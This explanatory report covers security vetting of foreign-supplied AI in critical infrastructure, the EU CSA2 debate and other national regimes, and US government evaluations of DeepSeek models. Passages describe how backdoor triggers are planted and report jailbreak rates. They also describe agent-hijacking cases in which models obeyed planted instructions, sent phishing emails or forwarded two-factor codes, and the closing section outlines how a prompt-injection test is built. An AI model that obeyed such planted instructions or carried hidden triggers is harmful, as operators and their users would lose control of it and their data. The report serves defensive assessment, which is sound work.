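# Security vetting and reassessment of foreign-supplied AI in critical infrastructure

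## What is being vetted, and what can go wrong?

Supplier vetting means judging, before or after a purchase, whether a supplier and its product are safe enough for a given use. Governments and companies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) from abroad that helps run electricity grids, water systems, railways, hospitals and banks. Such services are critical infrastructure, which a 2001 US law defines as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*). The US government sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the federal audit office, GAO. An operator is the company or public body that runs part of this infrastructure.

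Which suppliers count as foreign depends on the operator's country. Harrell (2025) notes in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* that the Chinese firm ZPMC made 80 percent of the cranes at American cargo ports, and that the United States has restricted new Chinese cranes over fears of espionage. China has placed its own security restrictions on American chips and computers, and a growing number of European officials want to depend less on both countries.

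AI is used at several levels of infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency with eight other American and allied agencies, places most predictive models close to the equipment, where they monitor for faults, balance loads or forecast when a part will need replacing. Large language models are mostly used on the business side, with data from the plant. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and it may need an internet connection to work.

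### Four forms of supply

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the forms. A regional grid company in Europe, to which American and Chinese suppliers are equally foreign, uses three AI products.

Product A is a hosted model that forecasts electricity demand. It runs on computers owned by its American supplier or a cloud company, so the grid company must send data out over a network to get each forecast.

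Product B is a maintenance assistant that answers technicians' questions about faults and manuals. It runs on the grid company's own servers. It is a derivative model, built by further training a Chinese open-weight model, which is one whose numerical parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. A domestic software firm did this training and sells the product, and its invoice does not have to mention the original model's Chinese origin.

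Product C is a set of battery controllers from a foreign manufacturer. Its AI is an onboard system because it runs inside each controller, where it decides when the battery charges and discharges. The manufacturer has a channel for sending updates. This is a form of retained access, which means any ability a supplier keeps after installation to read data, send updates, change behaviour or stop the system.

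The grid company could also have downloaded the Chinese model itself, with no domestic firm in between. The table includes that case.

| Form of supply | Who holds the operator's data | Who can change the system | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (Product A) | The supplier or its cloud company | The supplier, without touching anything at the operator's site | The supplier or the cloud company, by choice or under a government order |
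| Open-weight model that the operator downloads | The operator | The operator; the developer can publish a new version but cannot force it onto existing copies | The operator |
| Derivative model inside another firm's product (Product B) | The operator, if the product runs locally; otherwise the firm that sells it | The selling firm, through new releases; the original developer has no direct route | The operator, and the selling firm if the product has to check a licence online |
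| Onboard system with a supplier connection (Product C) | The device, and the supplier if the device reports back | The supplier, through the update channel | The supplier, if the channel accepts commands; the operator, by cutting the connection or the power |

These are the usual arrangements, but a contract can change them. CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can work without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off. A model developed in one country can also run on computers in another. If an American cloud company hosts a Chinese open-weight model, the operator's data goes to the American company, not to the Chinese developer.

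Many organisations could not fill in such a table for their own systems. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the survey, but the study's explanation is a general one. A company that buys a ready-made AI service buys several layers at once, and may have little or no view of how the supplier built the model, what data it relies on or how the supplier updates it.

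### Five harms

A foreign supplier's government can obtain the data an operator gives the supplier to make the product work, whether by legal order, by informal request or by breaking in. CISA singles out engineering records such as network diagrams, asset inventories and safety documentation, because they stay useful to an attacker for years. Measurements such as voltage, pressure and flow become outdated sooner, but they still show what a site is doing, and traces may persist in any model the supplier trains on them. Of the three products, Product A is the most exposed because it cannot work without sending data out, and Product B is the least exposed because it runs on the company's own servers.

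A model may also contain a backdoor, which is deliberately hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the backdoor trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the usual method, in which an attacker adds doctored examples to the training data so that the model learns an extra rule. In a 2017 experiment it cites, an image model recognised stop signs correctly until a sign carried a small yellow square, and then classified it as a speed limit sign. Later researchers used model compression as the trigger. Engineers routinely compress models to fit small devices, so a model that behaved well at full size could misbehave once it was inside a controller. In a hypothetical case, a backdoored Product B might give sound advice for months and then a dangerous instruction when one particular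 fault code comes up. Smith and Ingram caution that academic work on such attacks often ignores operational conditions, so the attacks may fail in real situations. They add that interfering with the software around a model is often more practical for an attacker who already has access to the computers.

A hostile update or command arrives after installation. Product C needs updates to fix faults, and the same channel could carry an instruction for every battery to stop at once. The supplier might send it willingly or under orders from its government, or a third party might take over the channel. In the best-known precedent for a third-party attack, hackers broke into SolarWinds in 2020 and inserted malicious code into an update to its software, which many governments and corporations used. As Plexal and GCSCC recount, this gave the hackers access to thousands of networks. Tests of connected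 buses and solar inverters have looked for similar paths. The supplier of a hosted model needs no update channel, because it can replace the model on its own computers, and the operator may notice only that the answers have changed.

A service can end without any tampering. The supplier may go bankrupt, discontinue the product, have a dispute with the customer or obey an order from its government, as happened when a US directive in June 2026 led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two of its models. Product A would stop the same day. Product B would keep running, but the original developer might stop publishing improvements. The effect on Product C would depend on how much of the controller's work needs the connection. Even if the controller kept working, it would become less safe over time without security fixes.

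Weak security can harm operators even when neither the supplier nor its government intends harm, because someone else can exploit a flaw in the product. Early in 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. As Smith and Ingram explain, these exploited a common file format that lets code run as soon as a user loads the model, and malicious files using the same weakness were still appearing a year later. In another case, attackers uploaded a package under the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. Installation software picked the false copy by default, which then sent out user names, system settings and files. Neither attack depended on the nationality of the model's developer.

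This last harm deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about foreign suppliers. Harrell observes that publicly reported Chinese hacking has generally not relied on help from China's international technology companies. Far more break-ins by outsiders are therefore publicly known than cases of sabotage by suppliers. Harrell still thinks the American concern about these companies is reasonable, because the scale of the hacking suggests that Beijing might use them in future, especially as they grow.

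Supplier vetting does not prevent attackers from using AI themselves. CISA's guidance for infrastructure sectors, which GAO summarises, separates attacks that use AI from attacks on AI systems and from failures in the design of AI. A criminal can use a Chinese open-weight model to write convincing phishing messages and send them to a grid company that owns no Chinese products. Supplier vetting also does not deal with invented facts, which domestic language models produce too. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

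*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, similar to Product B, in which the harms can combine. A grid operator uses a vendor's assistant that searches manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An adversary corrupts one of those sources, or a model update. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and a tired engineer accepts it. Other tools then reuse the wrong information, and neighbouring systems come under strain. An investigator might struggle afterwards to decide whether the supplier had been hostile, careless or unlucky.

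### Technical and non-technical risk

Authorities divide these dangers into technical risk, which comes from flaws or hidden functions in the product, and non-technical risk, which comes from who owns or controls the supplier and what its home government can make it do. On non-technical risk, CISA tells operators that foreign businesses are subject to the control and laws of foreign governments and may have to follow directions that run against a customer's interests.

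Backdoors and weak security are technical risks, at least in the sense that the evidence for them is somewhere in the product. The risk that a government will order a supplier to withdraw a service is almost entirely non-technical, because it does not depend on the quality of the model. Updates carry both kinds of risk. Engineers can establish that Product C accepts commands from its manufacturer, but they cannot determine by inspecting the controller whether the manufacturer would ever send a harmful one.

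The two kinds of risk therefore call for different evidence. Laboratories can test for technical risk, though imperfectly, but assessing non-technical risk means forecasting what a company and a state will do, which is hard to quantify. American agencies have struggled to quantify even general AI risks. GAO examined 17 risk assessments that federal agencies had written for infrastructure sectors. Only one estimated how likely the dangers were, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm, partly because the agencies had only 90 days and incomplete guidance.

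### What a home government can order

Legal powers are the most concrete part of non-technical risk, because anyone can read the statutes. Western governments worry most about China's. Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Article 16 allows their officers to enter restricted premises, question people and inspect files, and Article 28 provides for up to 15 days' detention, or criminal prosecution, for anyone who obstructs them.

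The same law also sets limits on intelligence work. Article 8 requires it to follow the law and respect human rights, Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers, and Article 27 lets people report abuses. It is doubtful how much these provisions protect a company. The text names no court that must approve a request for assistance, and WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* points out that it never defines obstruction or separates it from a mere failure to help. A supplier that wanted to refuse would therefore have little in the law to rely on. However, the law describes assistance in general terms and doesn't mention altering a product or sending a harmful update. It establishes that Beijing could pressure a supplier, but showing that Beijing has done so in a given case requires separate evidence.

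American law gives Washington different powers under separate statutes, one of which concerns data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, communications and cloud providers within US jurisdiction must disclose data in their possession or control, wherever they store it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* stresses the safeguards. For the content of communications, investigators can seek a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and the law does not permit bulk collection. Prosecutors should also approach a business customer directly where practical. The department does not discuss AI services, but its definition of a covered provider includes companies that offer the public computer storage and processing over a network, which would probably cover the supplier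 of Product A. Keeping the forecasting data in a European data centre would not by itself prevent US authorities from obtaining it.

Intelligence agencies have had a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let them target foreigners abroad without a court order for each person and direct American providers to help. That section expired on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain binding until they run out. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026. When that year ends, agencies will generally need a court order for each target unless Congress acts. By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and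 the warrant dispute* (2026).

The United States can also stop supply. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the department does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that the June order to Anthropic took this form. The order covered access to the models by any foreign person. A European operator could therefore lose a service because of a dispute it is not involved in, without having seen the letter that stopped the supply.

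All these laws act on companies, so how they can affect an operator depends on what the company still holds or controls. The American supplier of Product A has the grid company's data and can end the service, which exposes the grid company to both kinds of American order. If Beijing gave the Chinese developer of Product B an instruction, the developer would have no means of carrying it out on the grid company's servers. The risk with Product B comes from anything introduced into the weights before the domestic firm downloaded them, and from any newer version the firm adopts later. The manufacturer of Product C can reach every controller it has sold as long as the update channel stays open.

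## How do governments judge whether a foreign supplier can be trusted?

A government that fears such orders has to judge which companies would receive them and obey. Authorities therefore examine not only the product but also who owns the supplier, how close the supplier is to its home government and which laws bind it. Depending on the regime, they may judge a country, a company or a single component. In late November 2026 the member states of the European Union (EU) dropped a plan by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to judge whole countries.

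### The 5G toolbox

The EU first tackled the question for mobile networks. In January 2020 the NIS Cooperation Group agreed recommendations known as the 5G toolbox. The group is a forum of the member states' cybersecurity authorities, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Under the toolbox, each state should assess the risk profile of its suppliers and restrict high-risk ones in the most sensitive parts of the network, excluding them if necessary.

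The criteria came from a risk assessment that the group had published in October 2019. It focused on how likely a non-EU government was to interfere with the supplier. A strong link to a government counted against a supplier, as did home-country laws without democratic checks or the lack of a security or data protection agreement between the home country and the EU. Assessors also had to consider who owned the company and whether the government could put pressure on it, for instance because of where it made its equipment. Two more criteria were the company's ability to keep supplying and the quality of its products and security practices. The toolbox's recommendations were voluntary and included no rule for combining these criteria, so a state could treat the home country's laws as decisive or as one consideration among several.

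According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), most member states have laws that allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers but have applied those laws differently, and such suppliers still equip many 5G sites. The British think tank RUSI found that only 10 of the 27 states had fully implemented the toolbox, according to SC Media UK's *EU urged to strengthen risk assessment for critical infrastructure vendors*. RUSI describes Germany's 5G network as heavily reliant on Chinese suppliers and Spain's record as mixed.

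The Commission treats this unevenness as a weakness that leaves the whole market exposed. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, ask whether it might instead reflect governments' different judgments of their own exposure. RUSI's count cannot settle the question because it groups states that examined their suppliers and accepted the risk with states that never examined them.

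### The procedure in CSA2

With CSA2, a draft published on 20 January 2026, the Commission is trying to turn the advice into binding law and extend it well beyond telecoms. It covers organisations under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. In a question-and-answer document quoted by TechInformed, the Commission said it was targeting "strategic risks of undue foreign interference and critical dependencies". The draft defines non-technical risk as the likelihood that a non-EU country will influence a supplier in a way that could interrupt a service, compromise a product or leak data.

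The procedure starts with an assessment of a whole supply chain. For Product C, the foreign battery controllers in the earlier example, this would be the supply chain for electricity storage, which the Commission lists among its possible concerns. The Commission or at least three member states can ask the NIS Cooperation Group for the assessment, and the group has six months to identify the likely attackers, work out risk scenarios and propose countermeasures. If the Commission has reason to believe there is a significant threat, it can consult the member states and carry out the assessment itself.

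The Commission then decides which assets are "key". It considers whether an asset performs an essential and sensitive function, whether an incident could cause serious disruption or leak data, and whether operators depend on a small number of suppliers for it. For telecom networks, an annex lists the key assets in advance. According to the draft's explanatory notes, the mere possibility of connecting an asset is enough reason to consider its cybersecurity risk. A grid company therefore probably could not take its battery controllers out of scope by keeping them offline.

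Country designation was the next and most disputed step. The Commission could begin it based on the risk assessment or other sources, such as a member state's public statement. It would first look for laws or practices that make companies report software and hardware flaws to their government before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government that learns of a flaw early can exploit it before the manufacturer fixes it, and China has had a reporting rule of this kind since 2021. The Commission would also consider whether independent courts and democratic controls could correct such problems, whether hackers controlled from the country had carried out attacks that its government was unwilling or unable to help stop, and any further evidence in EU, national or NATO reports. If it found a "serious and structural" risk, it could designate the country.

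Every supplier based in a designated country, or controlled by its government, companies or citizens, would be considered high-risk. These suppliers could not hold EU cybersecurity certificates or help write European cybersecurity standards. They would also lose access to public contracts and EU funds for equipment used in key assets.

To enforce a ban on products from suppliers that a designated country controls, the Commission would need a list of those suppliers. It would identify the companies that supply the relevant components and ask them where they are established and who owns and controls them. If a company did not answer in time, the Commission could assume that the designated country controlled it. Before listing a supplier, the Commission would have to share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response. After weighing the economic effects and the availability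 of alternatives, it could then forbid certain types of operator from using the supplier's components in key assets. Operators would have time to remove equipment already in place, up to 36 months in mobile networks.

The Commission would have to put its main decisions, including designations and bans, to a committee of member states' representatives, which could block them by a qualified majority.

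None of these steps requires evidence about the supplier's own conduct, which becomes relevant only if the supplier asks for an exemption. The supplier would then have to show "with clear evidence" that effective measures would prevent undue interference by its home country. The Commission would have nine months to decide and could attach conditions such as regular outside audits. It would consider whether an exemption would harm the EU's interests, as well as the facts about the country that led to the designation, which no company can change. The lawyers on Mondaq observe that the draft does not define effective measures clearly enough for a supplier to know what to offer.

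The January draft also allowed the Commission to propose a ban on a single supplier without designating the supplier's country. The Commission could do this in exceptional circumstances, if the supplier posed a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states. The standard of proof is unclear because the explanatory notes refer to clear evidence, while the article requires only "sufficient reason to consider" that the risk exists.

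### Why member states dropped country designation

Governments had doubts about the proposal from the start. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* of 22 May 2026 records that they wanted more involvement and more clarity on how the Commission would identify key assets and high-risk suppliers. Several asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had chosen the right legal basis. The proposal rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, whereas national security is the responsibility of the member states. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* points to a recent non-binding opinion in *Elisa Eesti*, a case involving an Estonian telecoms operator, in which an adviser to the EU's top court affirmed that the EU cannot decide what a member state's security requires. At a debate on 9 June, several telecoms ministers still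 called the supplier mechanism the most sensitive part of the proposal, Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports.

Politico reported in the last week of November that the member states had agreed to delete country designation. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), the fullest retelling of that report, stresses fear of Chinese retaliation. The Netherlands had urged its partners to consider possible reprisals, and the EU had just agreed with China to limit imports of electric cars. Tom De Cordier, a partner at the law firm CMS who has advised clients on the proposal, said it was hard to imagine a more political decision than declaring a foreign state a structural threat.

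Under the proposal, the EU could still ban or remove particular companies' products, and EU-wide assessments of each sector would still consider influence from non-EU governments. Huawei therefore remains exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *l'UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays à risque* (2026). Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), published on 3 December, gives the same account of the change and also relies on Politico's reporting.

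The change is not yet law. According to iDNES.cz's *Brusel couvá. Plošný zákaz čínských technologií neprojde, státy chtějí posuzovat jednotlivé firmy* and a Czech commentary, the member states want a common position by the end of 2026, and the European Parliament is due to vote in February. In the final negotiations that follow, the Commission will probably defend its original model, according to the commentary. Czechia had proposed judging suppliers one by one, and France, Belgium and the Netherlands have similar ideas. Markéta Gregorová, the Czech lawmaker who leads the Parliament's work on the file, is moving in the same direction. But at a hearing summarised in EESC's *Cybersecurity Act*, she called for the EU to exclude high-risk suppliers decisively, on strict and objective criteria.

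Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament who is also working on the law, called the deletion unacceptable. He thinks an EU unwilling even to name its high-risk adversaries could become geopolitically irrelevant. The objection is mainly about political resolve, since Brussels could still ban a company without naming its country. It is also practical, because designating a country would have brought all its suppliers under the rules at once, including companies no authority had yet examined.

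Beijing had opposed the proposal since January, when its foreign ministry said the plan lacked a factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, and threatened "necessary measures", according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). In May a Chinese trade promotion body went further and objected to any use of non-technical risk that ties cybersecurity to a company's nationality, according to People's Daily Online's *China's int'l trade promotion body voices opposition to EU's cybersecurity act revision* (2026). China's chamber of commerce in Brussels called the November deletion a constructive step. It had also complained that the rules lacked a transparent, evidence-based method, according to Global Times' *Chinese chamber issues fresh warning over draft revision of EU Cybersecurity Act* (2026), and the deletion does not add one.

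European industry objected for its own reasons. Telecom operators would have to pay to replace equipment, and *Connect Europe GSMA Europe joint views on the CSA2 proposal* (2026) describes the supply-chain measures as going "far beyond what is necessary". The Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan complains of "guilt by association" in *Stanowisko Konfederacji Lewiatan w sprawie aktu* (2026), because the draft classifies companies by home country and ownership without properly considering each one. Eight associations, whose members include carmakers, cloud companies and electricity distributors, sent the negotiators a joint letter, reported by the Greek outlet Infocom. They want authorities to base each high-risk label on a technical assessment and on documented risks to the infrastructure in question, and to exclude suppliers only when milder measures are not enough. They also want restrictions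 based on a supplier's identity to cover only components that the supplier can still access to some degree after installation. These groups have money at stake, but their warnings about practical difficulties carry some weight because they come from a range of industries.

### Japan, Australia, Germany and China

Japan examines each planned installation. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government designates major operators and lists the important equipment in each sector. Since May 2024, a designated operator has had to file a plan before it installs such equipment or outsources its maintenance. The plan identifies the supplier and the makers of important parts, with details such as their countries of incorporation, main shareholders, directors' nationalities and places of manufacture. The minister responsible for the sector has 30 days, extendable to four months, to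 judge whether someone outside Japan is likely to use the equipment to disrupt the service. The minister can recommend changes or cancellation, and can order them if the operator refuses. The law names no country. In some circumstances, the minister can also act after approving a plan.

Australia's Technology Vendor Review Framework, announced in December 2024, is much less open. The government has published little about the criteria or results of its reviews. The Department of Home Affairs leads these reviews, which assess whether foreign ownership, control or influence makes a vendor's products a security risk. The framework is a policy and creates no power to ban anything, so the government has to use other laws to act on an adverse finding. One of these, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, lets a minister give an operator a binding direction after an adverse security assessment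 by ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The affected company can ask a tribunal to review that assessment.

Germany's review starts with the individual component. Its IT Security Act of 2021 required operators to notify the interior ministry before first using a critical component, and to submit the manufacturer's guarantee that it had no features suited to sabotage or espionage. The ministry could consider whether a foreign government controlled the manufacturer, whether the manufacturer had taken part in activities harmful to Germany or its allies, and whether the purchase fitted German, EU and NATO security goals. It could also prohibit a component already in use, for example because the manufacturer had made false statements or concealed vulnerabilities. In serious cases, it could extend a ban on one component to all critical components from the same manufacturer. A law in force since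 December 2025 revised these rules and made it easier for the ministry to extend them beyond telecoms.

Under China's Cybersecurity Review Measures, last revised in 2022, an operator of critical infrastructure must predict whether a purchase of network products or services could affect national security and, if so, apply for a review. The Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs the review with a dozen other agencies. The reviewers consider the risk of outside control, sabotage and data theft, and whether political, diplomatic or trade disputes could interrupt supply. The operator's contract must also bar the supplier from cutting off products or technical support without good reason. An ordinary review takes about two months, and a disputed one can take several months more.

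The office can also open a review itself. In March 2023 it began reviewing Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and in May it announced that Micron's products had failed the review because of serious security problems, which it did not describe in detail. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 AI chip, a step short of a completed review. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors.

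| Regime | Who decides | Unit judged | Before or after installation | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: CSA2 as proposed in January 2026 | The Commission, subject to a committee of member states | A country, then all suppliers from it; exceptionally a single company | Both | The country's laws and hacking record; the supplier's ownership and control | Hearing before listing, exemption request, EU courts |
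| EU: after the November change | Still under negotiation | A company | Both | Sector assessments that include foreign influence | Still under negotiation |
| Japan | The minister for the sector | A planned installation, including its suppliers | Before, with a limited power afterwards | The operator's filing on suppliers, owners and origin | Ordinary administrative appeals and courts |
| Australia | Home Affairs reviews; ministers act under other laws | A vendor and its products | Either | Foreign ownership, control or influence; intelligence | No published route for the review itself; a tribunal can review an ASIO assessment |
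| Germany | The interior ministry, with other ministries | A component and its manufacturer | Before first use under the 2021 procedure, and afterwards | State control, past conduct, the manufacturer's guarantee | Administrative courts |
| China | The Cybersecurity Review Office and partner agencies | A purchase of a product or service | Before purchase, or later on the office's initiative | The operator's risk analysis and contract; supply and data risks | None in the measures |

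In Japan, Germany and China, the formal procedure mainly involves the state and the operator, even though the supplier has the most to lose. CSA2 would give a supplier a clearer right to be heard before it is listed. But a hearing is of limited use if the only questions are where the company is headquartered and who controls it.

### Whether model weights count as a component

None of these regimes was written with downloadable model weights in mind, and their definitions fit some forms of supply better than others. Under CSA2, a component is any product, service or process that may be used in an operator's software or hardware. A hosted model such as Product A would almost certainly count as a service. The rules would cover the AI inside Product C together with the controller. The draft defines a product as an "element" of an information system, which probably includes weights that an operator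 downloads, but the text does not mention weights. The draft's list of supply chains that may carry risks includes cloud computing but not AI models.

Product B, the maintenance assistant that a domestic firm built on a Chinese open-weight model, is the hardest case. CSA2 would cover components that include other components from a high-risk supplier, so it could apply to Product B because of the Chinese developer, even though the seller is domestic. The seller might argue that further training had turned the weights into a new product of its own, or that a developer who publishes a file for anyone to download has not supplied it to anyone in particular, and the draft does not settle either point.

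The other regimes leave similar gaps:

- Japan's act covers "programs" as well as equipment. A model would need screening only if it formed part of a system on the government's list for the sector, such as one that controls the power supply.
- Germany's definition of an IT product has included software since 2021, but software becomes a critical component only through a further legal designation.
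- Australia's framework covers technology products and services in general. In February 2025 the government separately ordered its departments to remove the products, apps and web services of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The wording fits the app better than a copy of the weights inside another firm's product.
- China's review measures cover important software and cloud services, which could include a foreign model that a grid company uses internally. A separate set of rules governs AI services for the public. Under a 2024 technical document, providers of such services that build on another company's model have to choose one registered with the authorities, which makes it difficult to use foreign open-weight models.

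In their joint letter, the industry associations warn that if openly released models could be excluded because of their country of origin, Europe could end up dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU, Infocom reports. The concern is serious if many of the most useful open models come from countries the EU would restrict and European developers could not soon replace them. A grid company that replaced a Chinese model on its own servers with a hosted American one would be less exposed to a backdoor from China, but it would send its data abroad and risk a sudden cut-off like the one that followed the American order in June 2026. This trade-off is real even though the letter's signatories include cloud companies, which benefit from free models.

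### Country or company

The best reason to judge suppliers by country is that the danger comes from the state. China's intelligence law applies to every organisation in the country, so a company's good record is weak evidence of what it would do under orders. Much of the evidence about a country is public, whereas a company's cooperation with an intelligence service would be secret. A rule based on country is also quicker to apply to new AI developers, who may have no record to examine.

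Two suppliers with equally secure and well-tested products can still pose different risks if one's home government can force its companies to help it and the other's cannot. This weakens a common objection to treating such suppliers differently because of their home countries, which lawyers writing on Mondaq find hard to justify on security grounds. The objection is persuasive only to someone who thinks home-government pressure is unimportant.

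A stronger objection is that a country label ignores how much access a supplier keeps. If both suppliers were Chinese, the label would treat the manufacturer of Product C, which can update its controllers, the same as the developer of the model behind Product B, which cannot reach the operator's servers. A country label may also miss countries that could cut off a service. CSA2 includes the loss of a service in its definition of non-technical risk, but its main tests for designating a country concern software flaws, courts and hacking. The United States could pass most of those tests even though it can order a company to stop serving foreigners. China's review measures address this risk more directly, because reviewers consider whether politics could interrupt supply.

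Country labels also create legal and diplomatic problems. The iDNES.cz commentary argues that a blanket rule based on origin is easy to challenge in trade disputes. *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (Van den Bossche, 2026) examines whether the proposal is consistent with World Trade Organization rules.

Judging companies rather than countries avoids the diplomatic insult, but it may not change the outcome. According to the commentary, the criteria for countries would stay in the text and apply to companies instead. They cover whether the home state can access data, whether its courts are independent and how it handles software flaws. Two suppliers from the same country would get the same answers. Australia's experience suggests that criteria that name no country can still exclude its suppliers. In 2018 it warned telecom operators against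 5G vendors likely to be subject to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions. The warning named neither China nor any company, but it still shut out Huawei and ZTE. A judgement on a single company is also not necessarily fairer or better supported, as the unexplained finding against Micron shows.

Assessing each company separately is worth the extra work only if the assessment includes facts that can differ between suppliers from the same country, such as who owns the supplier, where the staff who can send updates are located, what data the supplier receives and whether it can stop the product. The home country's laws would still matter, but they would no longer decide the case alone. Most of these facts could already have supported an exemption under the January draft, so the main difference is the burden of proof. After a country designation, the supplier has to prove that it is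 safe, while in a company assessment the authority has to show that the supplier is dangerous. Conclusive evidence of either is rarely available, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the criteria do.

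## What do government tests of foreign AI models show?

An authority can learn who owns a supplier from documents, but someone has to run a model to learn how it behaves. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre now uses that longer name, and its duties include looking for backdoors in the systems of "adversaries".

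The evaluations mix results on three separate properties. Capability is how well a model does difficult work, including writing cyberattacks. Misuse resistance is whether the model refuses harmful requests from its own user. Deployer safety is whether the organisation running the model can rely on it to do its assigned job and ignore instructions from outsiders.

An operator mainly needs to know about deployer safety. Suppose the European grid company from the earlier example is considering Product B, the maintenance assistant built on a Chinese open-weight model. The assistant has to be competent, but it doesn't have to match the world's best model. Poor misuse resistance matters less to the company's decision, since criminals can use the same weights whether or not the company adopts the product.

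### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so the results describe the downloadable models, not DeepSeek's online service.

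NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking exercises. It was small in science and mathematics, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. CAISI also found that an American model did similar work for 35% less on average, but Cybernews points out that the cost comparison set DeepSeek's V3.1 against only one rival, the relatively small GPT-5-mini.

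The test of misuse resistance used jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

To assess safety for deployers, CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which planted instructions take over an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email). Agents running on R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Cybernews reports that in one test, attackers got DeepSeek's V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. TechRepublic reports that in another, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to an outsider in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models.

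CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American ones. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, TechRepublic reports. Technicians asking about transformer faults would rarely see these narratives. The difference between languages still matters to an operator, because a test in English can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in another language.

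All these results are now out of date. Tom's Hardware noted that the evaluation left out DeepSeek's V3.2, which was new at the time. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated a much stronger successor, V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. V4 Pro was also cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, so the earlier finding on cost no longer held. That evaluation covered only capability and cost, so applying the "12 times" figure to a current DeepSeek model means extrapolating from models more than a year old.

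### How an agent-hijacking test works

Agents are vulnerable to hijacking because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. If an email contains a sentence that looks like an order, the model may obey it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test built on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It works as follows:

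1. The testers build a simulated workplace, fill it with invented emails, files and appointments, and give the agent tools to read and act on them.
2. They ask the agent to do an ordinary job, such as summarising the day's messages.
3. They hide a malicious instruction in something the agent will read along the way. It might tell the agent to download and run a program from an unknown address.
4. They run the agent and record what it does.
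5. If the agent carries out the hidden instruction, they count a hijack. The share of scenarios that end this way is the attack success rate.

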